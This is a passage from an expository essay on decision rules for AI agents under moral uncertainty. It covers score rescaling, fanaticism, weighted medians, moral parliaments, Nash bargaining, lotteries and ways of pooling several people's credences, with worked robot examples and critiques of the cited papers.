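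This example also shows when not to rescale. Suppose an animal's life is worth half a human's on the broader version, and the options are an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals. The humans-only version scores them 0, 100 and 100, and the broader one scores them 0, 100 and 500. Rescaling both versions to the same range would make a human life worth a fifth as much on the broader version as on the humans-only one. MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend rescaling only when theories have no common unit, as a way to reach a decision and not as a claim about how the theories really compare.

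### Equal range

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that each theory's best option should count equally, and so should each theory's worst. In a formula:

t′(a) = (t(a) − min t) / (max t − min t)

Every theory's scores then run from 0 to 1. Lockhart compares this to an election, which counts each vote equally no matter how strongly the voter feels. A closer parallel is range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate between fixed limits.

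MacAskill and colleagues object that the rule favours theories that put almost everything at one extreme or the other. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist view on which lying is always wrong, and 99% in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony up to saving 10 billion lives. She can save her family from a murderer by lying. If the ranges cover everything anyone could do, the rule treats lying on the absolutist view as equal to condemning those 10 billion people on the utilitarian one. Saving a family is a tiny fraction of the utilitarian range, so under the rule Sophie mustn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

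The designer could avoid this by measuring the range over only the options at hand, but then the gap between a theory's best and worst options would count the same in every decision. Utilitarianism would have as much influence when the care robot chooses between two greetings, one slightly more cheerful than the other, as when a life depends on the choice. MacAskill and colleagues answer a version of this objection by saying that when theories share no unit, there is no fact about which of them has more at stake. That is a fair reply about comparisons between theories, but it doesn't help with comparisons within a single theory, and utilitarianism clearly implies that a life matters more than a greeting.

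### Equal variance

MacAskill and colleagues prefer *variance voting*, which gives every theory's scores the same spread around their average:

t′(a) = (t(a) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the theory's average score and σ is its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from μ.

For the care robot's three options, equal range and equal variance both choose pressing her, but they can disagree when there are more options. Suppose a robot has ten options and credence 0.5 in each theory. Utilitarianism scores one option 10, another 0 and the other eight 5. Deontology forbids five options, including utilitarianism's top-scoring one, and scores these 0 and the rest 1. With equal ranges, utilitarianism's top option gets 0.5 and loses to a permitted option that utilitarianism scores 5, which gets 0.75. With equal variances, the top option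 wins by 0.62 to 0.50. Deontology puts every option at one end of its scale or the other, so its scores have a high variance for their range, and variance voting gives them less weight than range voting does.

MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments that theories have equal influence when their scores have equal variance, both based on proofs by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. One starts from a theory that scores every option the same and so never affects the choice. On this argument, a theory has more influence the further its scores are from uniform. With two options, a theory's scores can be plotted as a point on a graph, and theories that score both options the same lie on a diagonal line. A theory that scores the options −4 and 1 is five times as far from that line as one that scores them 3 and 4. For any number of options, the distance is proportional to the standard deviation,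 so theories at equal distances have equal variance.

This argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance instead means the largest difference on any one option between a theory's scores and the nearest uniform scores, then theories with equal distances also have equal ranges.

MacAskill and colleagues find the other argument more convincing. It concerns an agent whose credence in one theory rises slightly, when the agent has no idea how the rest of its credence will be divided. The rise should improve the expected result by that theory's own scores, and theories have equal influence when this improvement is the same for each of them. Only equal variance scaling achieves this. A designer who has already listed the theories knows more than this agent, though, and a different scaling might balance the influence of those particular theories better.

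The main counterexample to variance voting involves splitting an option in two. MacAskill and colleagues give these scores:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have a variance of 54. With 0.39 credence in theory 1 and 0.61 in theory 2, D beats A by 13.42 to 13.12. If the agent's software lists two identical versions of D, the variances become 59.2 for theory 1 and 66.24 for theory 2. The rule then shrinks theory 2's scores more than theory 1's, and A wins by 1.66 to 1.65. They fix this with the measure they also use for the Borda rule. If the two versions divide D's share of the measure, D wins again. But the measure has the same weaknesses here as it does with the Borda rule, and simulated agents show that variance voting has further problems over a series of decisions.

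### Equal sum

Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes giving every theory the same total number of points, s, to distribute over the options:

t′(a) = s × t(a) / Σ t(b), summing over all options b.

Leicht's rule is modelled on cumulative voting, in which each voter has a fixed number of votes and may put several on one candidate. Scores can't be negative. Leicht argues that equal influence just means equal votes, as in a parliament where a faction's votes depend only on its size. For theories that only rank the options, Leicht spaces the points evenly and gives the lowest option none, which produces a version of the Borda rule.

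Unlike equal range applied to one decision at a time, the rule can give a theory more influence when more is at stake for it than for another theory. Suppose the choice is between a world of a trillion people with 100 units of well-being each and a world of a hundred people with 101 each. With s = 100, the total view gives the larger world almost all its points, while the average view gives the larger world 49.75 and the smaller one 50.25. The larger world wins if credence in the total view is above about 0.5%. The influence of stakes is limited, because no theory, even an absolutist one, can give an option more than s points.

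However, the sum depends on where a theory's zero is, and for many cardinal theories the zero is arbitrary. With s = 100, a theory that scores two options 0 and 10 gives them 0 and 100 points. Adding 90 to both scores doesn't change the theory, but the options now get about 47 and 53 points, which cuts the theory's influence by about 95%. Leicht thinks most cardinal theories have a natural zero, and that the rest can choose their zero to express their stakes. But a theory can't choose anything, as Leicht points out when dismissing worries about tactical voting, so the designer would have to choose the zero.

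The rule also favours theories that approve strongly of one option over theories that object strongly to one. Leicht considers this example, with s = 100:

| Option | Theory X | Theory Y |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 33 |
| b | 1 | 32 |
| c | 1 | 32 |
| d | 97 | 3 |

X scores d 96 points above a, while Y scores a only 30 points above d, so d wins if X has more than about 24% of the credence. With equal variances, X would need slightly more than half. Leicht replies that a theory that favours one specific option can reasonably have more influence when the agent must pick one, and that Y has more influence over which option comes second.

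I don't think a designer can accept that reply for a rule-based theory, because a prohibition has the same shape as Y. Suppose deontology forbids one of ten options and treats the other nine as equally good. It gives each of the nine about 11 of its 100 points. If another theory gives all of its points to the forbidden option, the robot will choose that option once credence in that theory exceeds 10%.

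Leicht also uses the measure to handle split options, but the paper's formula divides each normalised score by the option's share, which distorts the theory's own scores. If a theory scores lying 3 and honesty 1, and lying is split into two versions with half its share each, each version gets six times as many points as honesty instead of three times as many. Weighting the scores by their shares inside the sum would avoid this.

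### When a tiny credence decides

All three rescaling methods limit how much a theory can influence the result through large scores alone, though equal range did so poorly in Sophie's case. But if the theories share a unit, rescaling discards information about how much is at stake. Keeping that information can lead to *fanaticism*, in which a theory with very little credence determines the outcome because its scores are extreme.

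In the most extreme cases the scores are infinite. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so MEC forbids the lie. If Doug also has some credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, both options have an expected value of minus infinity, and MEC can't choose between them. They reply that factual uncertainty raises the same problem, since there is some chance that only churchgoers reach an infinitely good heaven, and that a solution for factual uncertainty should also work for moral uncertainty. They admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. They also suggest that an absolutist theory may only rank the options, not score them, in which case its ranking would enter the vote through the Borda rule.

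Szabo and colleagues show that finite scores are enough. In their example, a firefighting robot in the hallway of a burning building can attend to only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, a collapsed person will die before the firefighters arrive unless the robot controls the flames. The left-hand room is closed, and there is a 50% chance that the four people who live there are inside.

| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
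|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |

Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot would save two people on average. Deontology favours the right room, because the robot has an obligation to the person in immediate danger. The expected choiceworthiness of the left room is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99, and that of the right room is 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98. The robot therefore goes right, even though utilitarianism has 99% of the credence. It would do the same for any credence in deontology above about 0.011%.

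Rescaling the theories' scores to an equal range would send the robot left, by 0.99 to 0.01. Szabo and colleagues rule out rescaling because they assume the scores already share a scale, including a common zero. They argue that some moral claims really are this extreme, such as the absolute ban on torture in international law. However, they also describe deontology's scores as a numerical stand-in for the force of an obligation. A designer could just as well have used −100 as −10,000 to stand for "absolutely forbidden", so it is hard to tell in this example whether the theory is extreme or the number is arbitrary.

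They define fanaticism in terms of dominant groups of theories. A group is *dominant* if the voting rule ranks the options exactly as it would if the group's theories were the only ones, and the remaining theories on their own would produce a different ranking. A rule is *k-fanatical*, for a number k between 0 and 0.5, if a dominant group with total credence of at most k can be added whatever the options and existing theories are. A rule that is k-fanatical for every k, however small, is *Pascalian*, after Pascal's wager.

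The requirement that this always be possible is meant to exclude tie-breaks, which Szabo and colleagues find acceptable. For example, if two theories with equal credence score two options in exactly opposite ways, a third theory with 1% credence may decide which option is chosen.

### Trimming the extremes

MEC ranks options by a weighted average, and averages are sensitive to outliers. Szabo and colleagues borrow two remedies from statistics.

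For each option, the *k-trimmed mean* sorts the theories by the score they give it. It removes theories from the bottom of the list as long as their combined credence is no more than k, does the same at the top, and averages the rest. It may therefore remove different theories for different options. With k = 0.1, the firefighting robot removes deontology for both rooms and goes left.

An option's *weighted median* is its middle score when theories are weighted by credence. Theories that give a lower score have at most half the total credence, and so do theories that give a higher one. If two scores qualify, the rule averages them. The left room's median is −1 and the right room's is −2, so the robot again goes left.

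It isn't clear whether the trimmed mean rescales the remaining credences so that they sum to 1. The definition in the paper only sets the removed theories' credences to 0, which gives the rooms −0.99 and −1.98. The worked example reports −1 and −2, which are the rescaled figures. The robot goes left either way, but in other cases the difference matters. Take k = 0.1 and these scores:

| Theory | Credence | Option X | Option Y |
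|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 100 | 95 |
| Second | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0.1 | 110 | 90 |

Every theory scores X higher than Y. For X, the rule removes the second and third theories, leaving 0.8 × 100 = 80. For Y, it removes only the second, leaving 0.8 × 95 + 0.1 × 90 = 85. Y therefore wins, which violates the Pareto condition. Rescaling each total by dividing it by the remaining credence makes X win by 100 to about 94.

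But rescaling doesn't fix every case. Suppose the credences are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the theories score X at 1, 100 and 200 and Y at 0, 99 and 98. Again, every theory scores X higher. The rule removes the third theory for X, where its score is the highest, but not for Y, where its score falls between the other two. Y wins by 49.4 to 45 even after rescaling, because the rule removes only whole theories. If it removed exactly 0.1 of credence from each end, splitting a theory's weight where necessary, X would win by 50.5 to about 49.4. A designer who wants a trimmed mean should use this version.

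### Four theorems and what they leave open

Szabo and colleagues prove four results:

- MEC is Pascalian.
- Maximin, which picks the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest, is also Pascalian.
- The k-trimmed mean is fanatical for credences above k, but not for credences of k or less.
- The weighted median is not fanatical for any credence below one half.

For MEC, the proof adds one theory that ranks the existing favourite below some other option. Dividing the new theory's scores by its credence cancels the weighting, however small that credence. The favourite then loses if the gaps between the new theory's scores are larger than any gap the other theories can produce together.

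Maximin ignores credences. The added theory gives every option a lower score than any existing theory does, so its scores alone determine the choice. Szabo and colleagues point out that maximin is sensitive only to pessimistic theories. Adding a theory that gave both rooms large positive scores would not change the choice.

With the trimmed mean, a theory whose credence is above k is too large to remove, so it can dominate as it does under MEC. A theory with credence of k or less can't always dominate, as one counterexample shows. If one theory starts with all the credence and others are then added with a total of at most k, the rule removes all the added theories and the original ranking stands. The proof for the median uses the same starting point. The added theories have less than half the credence in total, so the original theory always provides the median.

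The last result shows only that a small theory can't take over every possible set of theories; it can still take over some. Suppose two theories have 0.495 credence each. One scores option A at 10 and option B at 0, and the other scores A at 0 and B at 9. On their own, they give A a median of 5 and B a median of 4.5, so A wins. If we add a third theory with 0.01 credence that scores A at 5 and B at 6, its scores are in the middle for both options, so they become the medians and B wins. A was ahead before the third theory was added, so that theory did more than break a tie. It changed the result by being moderate instead of extreme, which may be less worrying, but the weighted median doesn't guarantee that a theory's influence matches its credence.

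### The price of ignoring stakes

Under the weighted median, a theory with more than half the credence determines the outcome, however much is at stake according to the other theories. Szabo and colleagues concede this and call it a potentially serious drawback. They criticise MEC for letting a theory act as a dictator, but the weighted median gives the same power to any theory with a majority of the credence.

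MacAskill's scores for Susan's choice between one human patient and two chimpanzees show how much can be lost by using the median. If chimpanzees' welfare has no value, giving the human all of the drug scores 100, splitting it scores 99 and giving it all to the chimpanzees scores 0. If their welfare matters as much as a human's, the scores are 0, 199 and 200. With credence of exactly 0.5 in each view, the median splits the drug. With 0.51 credence that chimpanzees don't matter, it gives the human everything, which gains one point on that view and loses 199 on the other. MEC splits the drug until Susan's credence that chimpanzees don't matter exceeds 0.995.

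People routinely act on unlikely risks when enough is at stake, and MacAskill and colleagues give an example where this seems right for moral risks too. Peter Singer argues that failing to give money to save a distant child is as wrong as walking past a drowning one. Saving a child's life through an effective charity costs about $3,200 by the estimate MacAskill and colleagues use. They think it would be wrong to refuse to spend that much to give a drowning child even a one in ten chance of survival, and they conclude that someone with 10% credence in Singer's view should give the money. Singer's view would not affect the median if the other 90% of that person's credence were in a theory that permits keeping the money.

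Sophie's problem with the chicken also arises with the median. The firefighting robot might use expected values for the chance that the left-hand room is empty and medians for moral disagreement. Its designer would then have to classify every uncertainty as factual or moral, and the classification could change who gets rescued.

The median is easier to defend if the credences are shares of a population. Letting the majority decide is a familiar way to settle disputes, and a group can't gain influence just because its theory uses large numbers. The median is also somewhat resistant to people misreporting their scores. But majorities can seriously wrong minorities, and a rule that ignores stakes gives the minority no way to register how serious a wrong would be.

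Szabo and colleagues recommend a compromise, trimming with a moderate k, and leave the choice of k to future work. This keeps some sensitivity to stakes, but it only raises the credence at which fanaticism begins. With k = 0.1, the firefighting robot ignores deontology completely at a credence of 0.10. At 0.11 the rule no longer removes it, and the left room scores about −1,101 against −112 for the right, so the robot goes right even though 89% of the credence is in a theory that favours the left. In their later paper on credences that vary with context, Szabo and Modgil still list fanaticism as an unsolved problem.

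## Parliaments that bargain and decide by lottery

The rules described so far apply a formula to the theories' rankings or scores. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, proposed adding negotiation. In the *moral parliament*, which he developed with Toby Ord, each theory has imaginary delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. The number of delegates limits a theory's influence, so large scores alone can't dominate the result. But delegates can still concede minor issues to get what they want on major ones.

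Bostrom offered the parliament as a metaphor that seemed roughly right. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, using a voting method they call *proportional chances voting*. Each delegate casts one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before voting, delegates can trade votes, propose new options or agree on a compromise.

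### Why delegates compromise

Suppose the care robot has 0.6 credence in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, and the theories score its options as before.

| | Utilitarianism (60 delegates) | Deontology (40 delegates) |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 10 | 0 |
| Press her | 8 | 6 |
| Keep silent | 0 | 10 |
| Lottery if there is no deal | 6 | 4 |

Without a deal, the utilitarian delegates vote to report and the deontological delegates vote for silence. The lottery then gives a 60% chance of reporting, worth 6 to the utilitarians on average, and a 40% chance of silence, worth 4 to the deontologists on average. If all 100 delegates vote for pressing her, the utilitarians get 8 and the deontologists get 6, so both have reason to agree. Under a majority vote, the utilitarians could get 10 by ignoring the others and would have no reason to negotiate.

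The incentive depends only on what the delegates believe, so Bostrom and Ord have them bargain and vote as if a lottery will follow, while the parliament actually takes the option with the most votes. In the robot's case this changes nothing, because everyone votes for pressing her. When talks fail, taking the option with the most votes prevents one with very few votes from winning by luck. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but Newberry and Ord point out that we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't.

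This stipulation is harder to defend if the credences are population shares. The delegates then represent groups of residents, and the utilitarian residents give up two points to avoid a risk that doesn't exist. A minority that can't reach a deal gets no chance, although its delegates negotiated as if it had one.

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a comment in which Bostrom rules out blackmail among delegates but says he and Ord haven't fully specified the ban or the rule for setting the agenda. The ban matters because, under the lottery, five delegates in a hundred could threaten to vote for a disaster, giving it a 5% chance, unless the others gave way.

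Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament can find compromises that MEC misses. Suppose two theories each score their own favourite option 10, the other's favourite 0, and a third option 4. MEC never picks the third option, whatever the credences and units, because one of the extremes always has a higher total. Newberry and Ord think such a compromise can be more appropriate than either extreme. But delegates who believe a lottery will decide the outcome would not all accept the compromise, because the lottery's expected score is 5 for each side when credences are equal and more than 5 for the larger side when they are unequal. The parliament would agree on the third option only if its delegates were willing to accept a lower expected score to avoid risk.

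### Kira's dinner

In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing dinner. She would enjoy a pork pie most, linguine with clams next and lentil curry least. She splits her credence between a rule against eating pork and three versions of utilitarianism that differ over whose welfare counts. The table shows which dishes each view permits.

| View | Delegates | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
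|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | yes | no | no |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | no | yes | no |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | no | no | yes |
| No Pork | 20 | no | yes | yes |

My Favourite Theory chooses the pie. My Favourite Option chooses the linguine, which views with half of Kira's credence permit. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would choose the curry, by these steps:

1. The 60 delegates outside Human Welfare all strongly oppose the pie and try to bargain votes away from it.
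2. The ten Animal Welfare delegates also try to bargain votes away from the linguine, because they count the clams' welfare.
3. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, so the delegates settle on it, though it is not the first choice of many of them.

They call this a reasonable assessment, since the example contains no scores, but it seems to depend on trading votes about matters other than dinner. Human Welfare ranks the curry last, so its delegates would not give up a 40% chance of pie for a guaranteed curry unless they got votes on another matter in return. Vertebrate Welfare ranks linguine above curry because Kira would enjoy it more. If dinner is the only decision, linguine looks easier to agree on, because it is Human Welfare's second choice and Vertebrate Welfare's first, No Pork accepts it, and only ten delegates object.

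The hidden majority count can also go wrong here. If talks fail and No Pork's delegates vote for curry, the pie wins with 40 votes to 30 for each of the other dishes, and Kira eats it even though views with 60% of her credence forbid it. Delegates who expect a lottery wouldn't unite behind one alternative to prevent this, because they think the pie has a 40% chance however they divide their own votes.

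### Trading votes across decisions

Bargaining is more useful when the parliament has several issues to settle. Bostrom's example is a person with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism, who might live selfishly but donate some income to research on risks to humanity's survival.

Suppose six issues come up that matter equally to the egoists. The ten utilitarian delegates offer to vote with the egoists on five of them if 41 egoist delegates vote with the utilitarians on the sixth. The egoists expect to gain, because they believe their chance of winning rises by 10 percentage points on each of five issues and falls by 41 on one. The utilitarians gain too if the sixth issue matters at least 1.25 times as much to them as each of the others. The deal gives the utilitarian side 51 votes on the sixth issue, so it wins that issue under the hidden majority count.

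The utilitarian delegates only compared the sixth issue with the other five by utilitarian standards, and the egoists did the same by theirs, so nobody had to compare a unit of egoism with a unit of utilitarianism. Exaggerating all of a theory's scores tenfold wouldn't help its delegates, because they would still have only ten votes to trade on each issue.

With three issues instead of six, the same trade could fail. The utilitarians have only 20 votes to offer on the other two issues, so the egoists would give up fewer than 20 in return, leaving the utilitarians with at most 29 votes on the issue they care about. Those votes would be valuable in a real lottery, but they are worthless when the option with the most votes wins.

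Delegates have nothing to trade when there is only a single choice between two options, so the parliament can ignore stakes just as My Favourite Theory does. A participant in the LessWrong discussion calls this "pretty terrible" and says it would be wrong to rule such cases out, since someone might face an important decision on their deathbed. Another suggests that delegates could bargain over a policy for all possible decisions before learning which ones will arise.

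Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament that handles decisions one at a time can, like the voting rules Gustafsson criticises, make a series of choices that every theory rates worse than another available series. The alternative is to handle a lifetime of decisions at once, which they consider too complicated a problem to solve.

### Nash bargaining

To get a definite answer from a negotiation, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula based on the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining between people. (Nash voting, in which theories spend a budget of votes, is a different scheme.) The formula needs a *disagreement point*, d, which represents what happens if talks fail. Among the options that every theory rates at least as highly as d, the agent picks the one that maximises

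Π (t(a) − t(d))^c(t), multiplying over all t in T.

Each factor is a theory's gain over the disagreement point, raised to the power of its credence. Suppose the robot's disagreement point is the lottery, which is worth 6 and 4 to the two theories. Pressing her then gives each theory a gain of 2, and the product is 2^0.6 × 2^0.4 = 2. Reporting is worse than the lottery for deontology, and silence is worse than the lottery for utilitarianism, so neither option is eligible.

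Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten multiplies every option's product by the same number, which leaves the winner unchanged. Adding a constant to the scores has no effect either, because the subtraction cancels it. The formula therefore doesn't need the theories' scores to be on a common scale.

It can still account for stakes within each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must donate $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism, which gives much more weight to the donation, and 50% in common-sense morality, which gives much more weight to the killing. The scores list utilitarianism first and common-sense morality second.

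| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the parliament decides both choices together, with each theory's lowest score among the serious contenders as the disagreement point, Jenny lets two people die and donates to reducing extinction risk. This follows each theory on the issue it treats as more important. If the parliament decides the choices separately, the formula has her toss a coin for each. She then has a 25% chance of both killing someone and donating to the homeless, a combination that both theories rate far below the compromise.

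Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, and consider it a serious objection because there seems to be no principled way to decide how many choices to bundle together. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Almost anyone can settle Jenny's two choices together, but nobody can plan the rest of their life in detail. This limit is sensible for people, but it means that two robots with identical credences could act differently because one can plan further ahead.

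### If the talks fail

Because the delegates are imaginary, someone has to choose their disagreement point, and that choice can decide the outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several: the worst available score on each theory, a lottery over the theories' favourite options, and the result of doing nothing.

Suppose theory 1 has 99% of the credence and theory 2 has 1%, and the disagreement point is doing nothing.

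| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing | −1,000 | −1 |

The formula chooses B, the option theory 2 rates highest, because moving from A to B reduces theory 1's gain from a deal by only a thousandth but doubles theory 2's. Theory 1's bargaining position is weak because the disagreement point is so much worse than a deal by its standards. Exaggerated scores can't cause this, because the formula ignores the size of the units, but an unlucky choice of disagreement point can. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore describe their approach as more resistant to fanaticism than MEC but not immune.

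Kaczmarek and colleagues take their disagreement point from markets. Each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the theory's credence, and spends it alone unless a deal would benefit everyone involved. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original formula, without the powers, because credence already determines the shares.

In one of their examples, Jane is giving away her savings and has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. If she gives half to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out and the result scores 0 under both theories. Giving everything to a malaria charity scores 3 under both, so the representatives agree to do that. If one theory had instead favoured deworming and the other soup kitchens, which don't undermine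 each other, the representatives might have found no better deal than splitting the money. Under MEC, Jane would usually give it all to one charity.

In the 2019 version of their article, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than at least one version of MEC that rescales the theories' scores. In the published version (2024), they call it an open question which is better.

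### Real lotteries

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula can recommend a lottery. When two theories disagree about which of two options is better, and the disagreement point is each theory's worst score, the formula gives the option each theory ranks higher a probability equal to the credence in that theory. The firefighting robot would go left with 99% probability and right with 1%, whether deontology's lowest score was −10,000 or −10 million.

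*Random dictatorship* gives this result. It picks one theory at random, giving each theory a probability equal to its credence, and follows the one picked. Unlike proportional chances voting, it involves no bargaining beforehand. Ecoffet and Lehman describe two flaws.

One is that it never picks a compromise:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Theory 2 | 100 | 99 | 0 |

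B is worth 99 out of 100 to both theories, but neither ranks it first, so the rule always picks A or C. With equal credences, each theory gets 50 on average. Delegates who could bargain before the draw would agree on B.

The other flaw is that repeated draws make rare disasters likely. Suppose an agent could shut down the internet forever, and the only theory that favours this has a credence of 0.001. A single draw has a one in a thousand chance of selecting the shutdown. Over n independent draws, the chance of selecting it at least once is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 63% after 1,000 draws and over 99% after 5,000. An agent that drew once a second would probably shut down the internet within 12 minutes.

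The designer could make one draw for the agent's whole policy instead of one per action. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work, because many teams might deploy agents, each with its own draw. An agent would also seem to need a new draw whenever its credences were updated. Bargaining fails too if the theory's delegates want only the shutdown, because the other delegates then have nothing to offer them. The hidden majority count solves the problem, because a theory with one vote in a thousand never wins.

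Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about whether the agent should actually decide by lottery. In one of their cases, someone has 10% credence in a theory that says to push a man in front of a trolley to save two people, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. No deal is possible, so a lottery leaves a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version of their theory, in which the agent takes the option with the highest chance in the lottery, which here means not pushing the man.

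### Delegates built from language models

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, propose using language models as the delegates. Each delegate represents a theory, such as deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics, and consists of three models: a generator, a modifier and an evaluator. Given a moral question, the parliament works as follows:

1. Each generator writes an answer that fits its theory.
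2. The answers go round in a circle until every other delegate's modifier has revised each one.
3. Each evaluator scores every finished answer from 0 to 1 according to its own theory.
4. The system weights the scores by credence, adds them up and returns the answer with the highest total.

In one illustration, twenty people are stranded on a desert island with little food. The utilitarian answer gives people food according to how much they can contribute to the group. The virtue ethicist's modifier changes the amount to what each person needs to be productive and adds that people should donate any extra. The deontologist's modifier makes donating an obligation.

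Training would reward a modifier when its revised answer scores well on its own theory and on all the theories together. It would get a bonus for producing the top-scoring answer, but only if its own evaluator's score was above a threshold. This rule is meant to stop modifiers from abandoning their theories to please the others. Ouwerx and colleagues also worry that a modifier might delete an answer and start again. Even if it could only add text, it might call the existing answer immoral and then propose its own.

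They write that the delegates believe in proportional chances voting, but the procedure they specify contains no lottery and no vote trading. Its last step applies MEC to scores between 0 and 1. Any compromise would have to come from how training rewards the modifiers.

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers to moral questions, with human-chosen scores for each theory, then asked the chatbots to score 20 more. For comparison, they asked for one overall score per answer, without giving examples. They measured error as the sum of squared differences from the human scores.

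| Chatbot | One score, no examples | Three scores, with examples | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 | 35.2% |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 | 64.3% |

The error fell by 57.3% on average, but the typical error with three scores was still about 0.22 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison also favours the evaluators, because they had examples and because one number can't match three different human scores. One test answer says that people shouldn't lie even when it hurts nobody. Humans scored it 1 for deontology and 0.1 for utilitarianism, so any single score must be off by at least 0.45 on one of them.

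## Combining the credences of many people

The agent needs a single credence in each ethical theory, whether it chooses between actions by voting, bargaining or lottery. A designer who questions everyone in a care home gets dozens of credences in each theory and has to pool them into one, and the pooling method can change what the agent does.

### Three ways to pool

Suppose a resident, her daughter and a nurse each divide their credence among the care robot's three theories. The last three rows show their answers combined, with equal weight for each person.

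| | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Ethics of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Daughter | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Nurse | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Linear pool | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Medians | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

*Linear pooling* takes a weighted average. If cᵢ(t) is person i's credence in theory t, and wᵢ is the person's weight, with all the weights summing to 1, the pooled credence is

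c(t) = Σ wᵢ × cᵢ(t), summing over all people i.

*Logarithmic pooling*, also known as geometric pooling, multiplies the credences instead of adding them and uses the weights as powers:

c(t) = Π cᵢ(t)^wᵢ / Z, multiplying over all people i.

Z is the sum of these products over all the theories, so dividing by it makes the pooled credences sum to 1. *Median pooling* takes the middle credence in each theory.

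In the table, deontology ranks above the ethics of care under the linear pool but below it under the logarithmic pool, because one low number reduces a product more than an average. If anyone gives a theory a credence of 0, its logarithmically pooled credence is 0 regardless of the other people's credences. If three people are each certain of a different theory, every product is 0 and the logarithmic formula is undefined.

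The medians in the table sum to only 0.9. Each median can come from a different person's answers, so they need not sum to 1. If three people each split their credence equally between two of the three theories, each leaving out a different one, all three medians are 0.5 and sum to 1.5. If each person is certain of a different theory, all three medians are 0.

Dividing the medians by their total makes them sum to 1 unless they are all 0. But a median's main attraction is that people gain nothing by exaggerating, and *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) points out that rescaled medians lose this property. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) studies a better fix for people who are dividing a budget among projects, which is mathematically the same problem. For n people, the method adds n + 1 invented "phantom" votes to the real votes on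 each project. The phantom votes are the same for every project, and they are raised from 0 until the medians sum to the whole budget.

*Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) describes a version called Independent Markets, which keeps the phantoms evenly spaced. In the care home example, the four phantoms stop at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The medians of the seven votes are then 0.5 for utilitarianism and 0.25 for each of the other theories.

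The methods differ most when each person is certain of a single theory. If 51 residents are certain of utilitarianism and 49 of deontology, linear pooling and Independent Markets both give 0.51 and 0.49. The plain medians are 1 and 0, and the logarithmic pool is undefined. Plain medians and logarithmic pooling are therefore unsuitable for a designer who wants credences to represent shares of a population.

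### What each method keeps consistent

A strong formal argument supports linear pooling. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) presents a theorem that, with three or more theories, only linear pooling meets two conditions. First, if everyone has the same credences, the pooled credences should match them. Second, the pooled credence in any theory or group of theories should depend only on people's credences in that theory or group.

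Logarithmic pooling fails the condition about groups. If the designer lists deontology and the ethics of care as one "non-utilitarian" theory and adds up each person's credences in them, the linear pool still gives utilitarianism 0.40, but the logarithmic pool's figure falls from 0.387 to 0.355. Utilitarianism loses influence because the designer grouped the other theories, even though nobody's credence in it changed. This is awkward when philosophers disagree about which views count as separate theories.

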